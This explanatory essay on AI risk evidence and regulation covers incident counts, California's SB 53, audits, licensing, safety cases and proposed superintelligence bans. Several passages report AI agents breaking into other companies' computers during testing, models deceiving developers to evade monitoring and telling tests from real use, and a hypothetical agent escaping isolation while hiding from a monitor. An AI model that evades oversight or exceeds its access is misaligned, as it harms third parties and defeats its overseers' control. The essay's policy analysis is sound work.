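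The same miles provide much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of human driving would result in only about three deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's fleet, one of the largest driverless fleets in the world, had driven only about that far by the summer of 2026.

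A good average, such as the 82 percent figure, can also hide a weakness in a particular setting. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said there had been no collisions or injuries, then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, which human drivers rarely do.

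The suspension is also a good example of controlled deployment. The failures came to light while they were still near misses, the regulator could withdraw the cars from freeways, and Waymo kept them running on city streets. This was possible because even the worst car crash can kill only the people in the car and those nearby, leaving others able to change the rules afterwards.

The measured rate of small harms is weak evidence about the risk of a far larger one. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. A hypothetical AI system might prevent 82 percent of those deaths, or about 33,000, but also have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 80,000 deaths a year on average, more than twice the number of lives saved. Yet there would be a 99.99 percent chance that nothing had gone wrong after ten years, and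 the system's record would then look the same as that of a system without the flaw. More driving data would make the 82 percent estimate more precise but would barely improve an estimate of the risk to everyone.

Driverless cars have no plausible way to kill everyone, so a regulator can judge them mostly by their measured crash rate. Waymo's record supports the view that developers can introduce some AI products carefully and make them safer than what they replace. Anyone extending that conclusion to an agent that can break into other companies' computers must first show that the agent's worst possible failure is also limited.

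### Counting incidents

No similar rate exists for AI as a whole. The best-known list is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically searching news stories.

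These totals show that AI causes many kinds of harm, but not whether it is becoming safer, because they don't count how often people used AI without trouble. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If AI use in general had tripled like that, incidents per user would have fallen by nearly half despite a 56 percent rise in incidents. The archive also includes misuse, such as faked videos made for fraud, and it counts a chatbot's embarrassing answer and a fatal crash as one entry each.

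Whether an event enters the lists depends heavily on who finds out about it. Journalists notice a crash in a city street more readily than a person who lost a benefit because of a faulty program, and they usually can't see what happens inside an AI company. The anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the July break-in had been happening internally for a while. State laws in California and New York did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in, because they apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* calls it lucky that the public heard about the break-in, and suggests that OpenAI may have felt forced to disclose it because Hugging Face already had.

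Publicity can also make incidents seem clustered. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases after OpenAI's made headlines, so a chart of reported break-ins would jump in the summer of 2026 even if the true rate had been steady all year. A quiet period is just as hard to interpret, because a company that stopped monitoring its tests would have fewer incidents to report.

Expert reviews try to correct for these gaps by adding laboratory test results. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, five months before the break-in. It judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but that those abilities were improving. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. Bengio's group says governments face an "evidence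 dilemma". If they act early, they may choose rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

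## Who has to prove what under current AI rules

Lawmakers have mostly handled this dilemma by letting companies release AI systems while requiring them to publish what they know about the risks. Other proposals are much stricter, and a few would forbid the most powerful systems. The table lists the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026, roughly from most permissive to strictest.

| Rule or proposal | Who must produce evidence | Standard | Who judges | If nobody produces any |
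|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | The injured person | More likely than not | A court | The claim fails |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer's own published framework | The courts, if the attorney general sues | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | Controls work as intended | A committee of the developer's board | No legal penalty |
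| Company policies | The developer | Thresholds it sets itself | The developer | It has promised to add safeguards or wait |
| EU rules for the largest models | The developer | Risks it can defend as acceptable | The European Commission | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| Licensing (proposed) | The developer | Government safety standards | A regulator or independent auditor | The model stays off the market |
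| Ban on superintelligence until it is safe (proposed) | Whoever wants to build it | Broad scientific agreement and public support | Nobody named | Nobody may build it |

### Paying for harm afterwards

Where no special rule applies, a company can release an AI system without getting approval, and the courts deal with any harm afterward. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. This is hard when the company holds the records and even its engineers can't fully explain what the system did.

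The law can make this easier for victims. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to blasting with dynamite, the company pays even if it was careful, although the victim still has to prove what caused the harm. Alternatively, a court can presume that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise, as happens in many claims against airlines. A European Union directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, uses similar presumptions for software, including AI. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one and a defect seems likely.

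Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what they own. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The average damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its average loss is $1 billion. It would lose money by spending $3 billion to remove the risk, even though everyone else would gain far more.

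A new California law, SB 813, links liability to evidence gathered before an accident. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the law lets the state approve independent auditors, whom developers may choose to hire. If someone later sues, the audit is relevant to whether the developer is liable but doesn't settle the question. This gives careful developers a reason to pay for an audit but doesn't require careless ones to get one.

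### Publishing what the company knows

California enacted SB 53, its main law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

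Under SB 53, nobody has to approve a model before its release. A developer that found a serious danger would have to disclose it, but the law would block the release only if the developer's own framework ruled it out. The maximum fine for violating that framework is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and only the attorney general can sue.

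California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. One kind of incident under the California law, which appears similar to the July break-in, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. It can count even if nobody is hurt, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a developer can decide that a small incident doesn't count. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack.

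SB 53 explicitly assigns a burden of proof only in its whistleblower protections. A safety employee who says the company punished her for reporting a danger must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report, which is stronger evidence than California requires from a company that releases a model.

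Supporters see the law as a way to learn enough to write better laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own precautions and the government checks their claims, because companies have most of the expertise. This makes sense if officials can tell when a company is wrong. They will also need enough incident reports to learn from, and many near misses may go unreported because the reporting threshold is high.

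### Auditors

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits from 2028. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough or the model is dangerous. Trade groups called the requirement premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The NYU centre thought there was enough time to put both in place before the audits begin, and that the requirement would encourage people to do so. New York's legislature had included audits in its bill but dropped them after months of negotiation.

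A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make vague ones. The NYU centre quoted one framework in which the developer says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find that the developer has broken this promise, because the wording allows it to consult nobody. A state could prevent this by setting minimum contents for a framework, as the centre wants other states to do.

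In the White House accord signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX, agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will check that these controls work as intended, and a committee of independent board members will oversee them.

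On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for the board committees to meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass audits that checked very different things.

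The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company that hired no auditor could keep selling its models, though it would be embarrassed and might make Congress more willing to legislate. The American campaign group ARI (2026), which wrote to the Senate with many others two weeks before the accord, wanted the government to set the standards and make independent audits compulsory.

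### Company policies and the European rules

The companies' own policies sound stricter than most of these laws. Several companies have promised to hold back a model, or even stop developing it, if it becomes too dangerous for their safeguards. But each company sets its own threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. It can also change the policy, and SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

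Competition can weaken these promises too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short, partly because it thought less careful companies would take the lead if one company paused alone. That reasoning may be correct for each company, but if they all follow it, the burden of proof shifts back to critics when competition is most intense.

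The European Union's AI Act makes it harder for a company to excuse itself in this way. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the largest general-purpose models, broadly those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of California's threshold), to assess and reduce serious risks. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

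A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Those who sign it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, go ahead only if the model stays within that limit, and explain their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, but they don't have to wait for approval. The burden of proof is divided because a developer has to make a case for each model, but the Commission has to act if it finds the case weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared the code with American state laws and found that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation.

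### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, the model would stay off the market until somebody approved it. China already has a version of this, in which companies must assess the security of a public chatbot and register it with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard called for acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. Much of that testing concerns political content. A standard that permits a 10 percent failure rate might be tolerable for awkward answers, but it would be useless for catastrophic risks.

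The United States came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2026. In April, Anthropic alarmed the White House with its restricted release of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June order only invited companies to let the government test their models before release.

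In September, senators of both parties discussed a compromise. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government might also be able to block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* adds that the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps, though it was unclear what would count as reasonable. Developers would have to produce evidence when asked, but the government would have to act to keep a model off the market, just as American regulators had to act to keep a drug off the market under the 1938 law.

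*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, proposed something closer to a licence. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* outlines the proposal, under which a federal agency would write safety standards and independent auditors would verify that a model met them before its release. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said that it was unclear what they would do about AI and that the states might move faster. California published recommendations for safety standards and emergency powers on 18 November.

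A licence for release would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI was still testing those models. To cover such accidents, a regulator would have to approve the conditions under which a company tests a powerful model or uses it internally. That would mean inspecting the company's daily work, as nuclear regulators do, and not just its finished products.

### How a safety case works

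A licence applicant needs a way to set out its evidence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, the evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, and the argument explains why it does. Reviewers then look for defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail.

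Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent internally and claims that the agent won't break into anyone else's computers. The company argues that the agent can't reach the internet and that, if it did, a monitor would alert staff, who would shut it down. As evidence, the company reports that security specialists tried for two weeks to get out of the agent's isolated environment and failed, that the monitor caught 80 of 100 staged break-ins, and that staff stopped the agent in time in nine of ten drills.

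Reviewers who thought the isolation 90 percent likely to hold could work out the remaining risk. The agent succeeds only if the isolation fails and either the monitor misses it or the staff respond too late. The probability is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. A reviewer might then object that an agent clever enough to break out would probably be clever enough to hide from the monitor. If the monitor would catch such an agent only 30 percent of the time, the risk rises to 7.3 percent. The company could answer this defeater by staging harder break-ins, or by cutting the cable to the internet. It might find that it can't answer it, in which case the claim is too strong for the evidence.

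Lee and colleagues explain that each part of a safety case is harder to make for AI. Aircraft designers know in advance what each component should do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. If a hospital or bank builds a product on someone else's model, that model may change without notice, so the safety case made last month describes a different system. Because there is often no agreed measure of safety, developers argue that a model is no more dangerous than whatever people use now. This comparison proves little if nobody ever showed that the older system was safe, and a series of such comparisons can hide a steadily growing risk.

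Lee and colleagues offer templates for common arguments and propose that regulators check each case and keep a register of the approved ones. Good templates could stop developers from forgetting an obvious step. But they can't supply missing evidence, and a familiar layout may make a weak argument look stronger than it is.

Researchers also disagree about how much confidence a finished safety case deserves. In 2025 Stephen Barrett and his co-authors examined a safety case arguing that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence in the case, although trying to do so helped them improve it. This helps engineers find weaknesses, but a regulator who must decide whether a risk is above or below 1 percent still can't tell which it is.

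Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who also questioned Perrow's theory of normal accidents, has long objected that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she would have them try to show that it is unsafe instead. Moses thinks AI companies have already shown this bias toward evidence of safety, and that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, such as agents that have gone out of control. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July break-in, predicted in January 2025 that if powerful AI arrived soon, companies would be unlikely to produce safety cases good enough to rule out serious risk, but would go ahead anyway.

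These criticisms are good reasons not to rely on a safety case that only the people who wrote it have checked. They are weaker reasons to abandon safety cases, because a developer that can't make a convincing one has still learned something about its system, and a licensing authority could refuse it permission to release the model. Under a voluntary policy, the company can release the model anyway.

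### Pacing and prohibition

An open letter of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The letter's conditions set the strictest burden of proof in the table. A developer could satisfy a regulator and still fail to persuade enough experts, and the letter doesn't specify who would decide when they agreed. The public support condition concerns consent, so a developer couldn't meet it with evidence of safety alone.

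The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI drafted the bill, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that more than 70 parliamentarians had called on the prime minister to adopt it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities. Their bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new agency set safety rules, according to Common Dreams.

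Miotti defines superintelligence as groups of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Under that definition, no developer could meet a burden of proof, because a system shown to be controllable would not be superintelligence. The difficulty would be deciding whether a system still in training is likely to become uncontrollable. The ban might seldom apply if officials had to prove that it was, while requiring developers to prove that it wasn't would create something like a licensing system for every large training run.

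Miotti was answering Dario Amodei's September essay, which warned of a botnet and argued for slowing AI's improvement so that work to prevent its dangers could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed, as did Musk. Amodei had once hoped companies would compete to be the safest, but had come to think this was not enough. Miotti replied that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand".

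Amodei and Miotti disagree about what should happen if nobody learns how to control superintelligence. Amodei's proposal would let companies keep improving their systems, but more slowly, while Miotti's would bar them from building superintelligence. The proposals would be more similar if Amodei's strictly required companies to wait for safety work to catch up, because they would then have to stop whenever that work stopped. But someone would have to judge whether it had caught up, and if the companies did this themselves, they would be deciding whether they had met their own burden of proof.

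Slowing down would help if researchers used the time well, contrary to Miotti's claim that it would achieve nothing. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a reliable way to control superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in three years, they have a 27 percent chance of finding one first (1 − 0.9³). If slowing down delays it to six years, the chance rises to 47 percent. That is a large improvement, but it leaves a 53 percent chance that superintelligence arrives before anyone can control it. An effective ban would prevent that for as long as it lasted.

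The ban might not last. Miotti wants a coalition of countries to enforce it through their influence over the supply of advanced chips, and says other AI development, including for defence, should continue. A government would therefore have to keep restricting a few enormous projects while companies improved the chips and methods that would make those projects cheaper.

### The case against strict burdens

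Opponents of strict burdens of proof often object first to the cost. Suppose a safety case costs $10 million to prepare. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on one, but a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 percent. The large company might welcome the requirement because it would keep out competitors. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California's largely did, but California's lawmakers acknowledged in the same law that smaller companies' models may become dangerous too.

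Large companies also have more opportunity to influence the rules. In August 2026 the White House discussed rules for the most advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, which prevents companies that can't read the rules from preparing to meet them.

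Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty. If a foreign company would build the same dangerous system a year later whatever the United States did, an American licensing rule would delay the danger by only a year, and the country would lose a year of benefits and perhaps a lead over the rival. A country can apply its rules to foreign products sold at home, as the European Union does, but not to a system that a foreign laboratory uses only on its own computers. This is why Miotti would combine a domestic ban with international agreements, and why Cantwell's proposal includes a direct line to China for AI emergencies. The objection is weaker against a rule that mainly prevents accidents at home, because a developer that breaks into its neighbours' computers does them the same harm whether or not it has a foreign competitor.

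Lawmakers may also write the wrong rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with compulsory disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A test that identifies dangerous models this year may miss next year's, and companies might keep passing it because the law still requires it. Disclosure rules avoid this problem, but they also let a company release a dangerous model as long as it reports accurately.

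Stricter rules can also produce paperwork that doesn't improve safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that it had missed the main danger, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. It also left many of the hazards it listed unresolved. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but have people who knew the aircraft write them, in far fewer pages. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would start by looking for what could go wrong.
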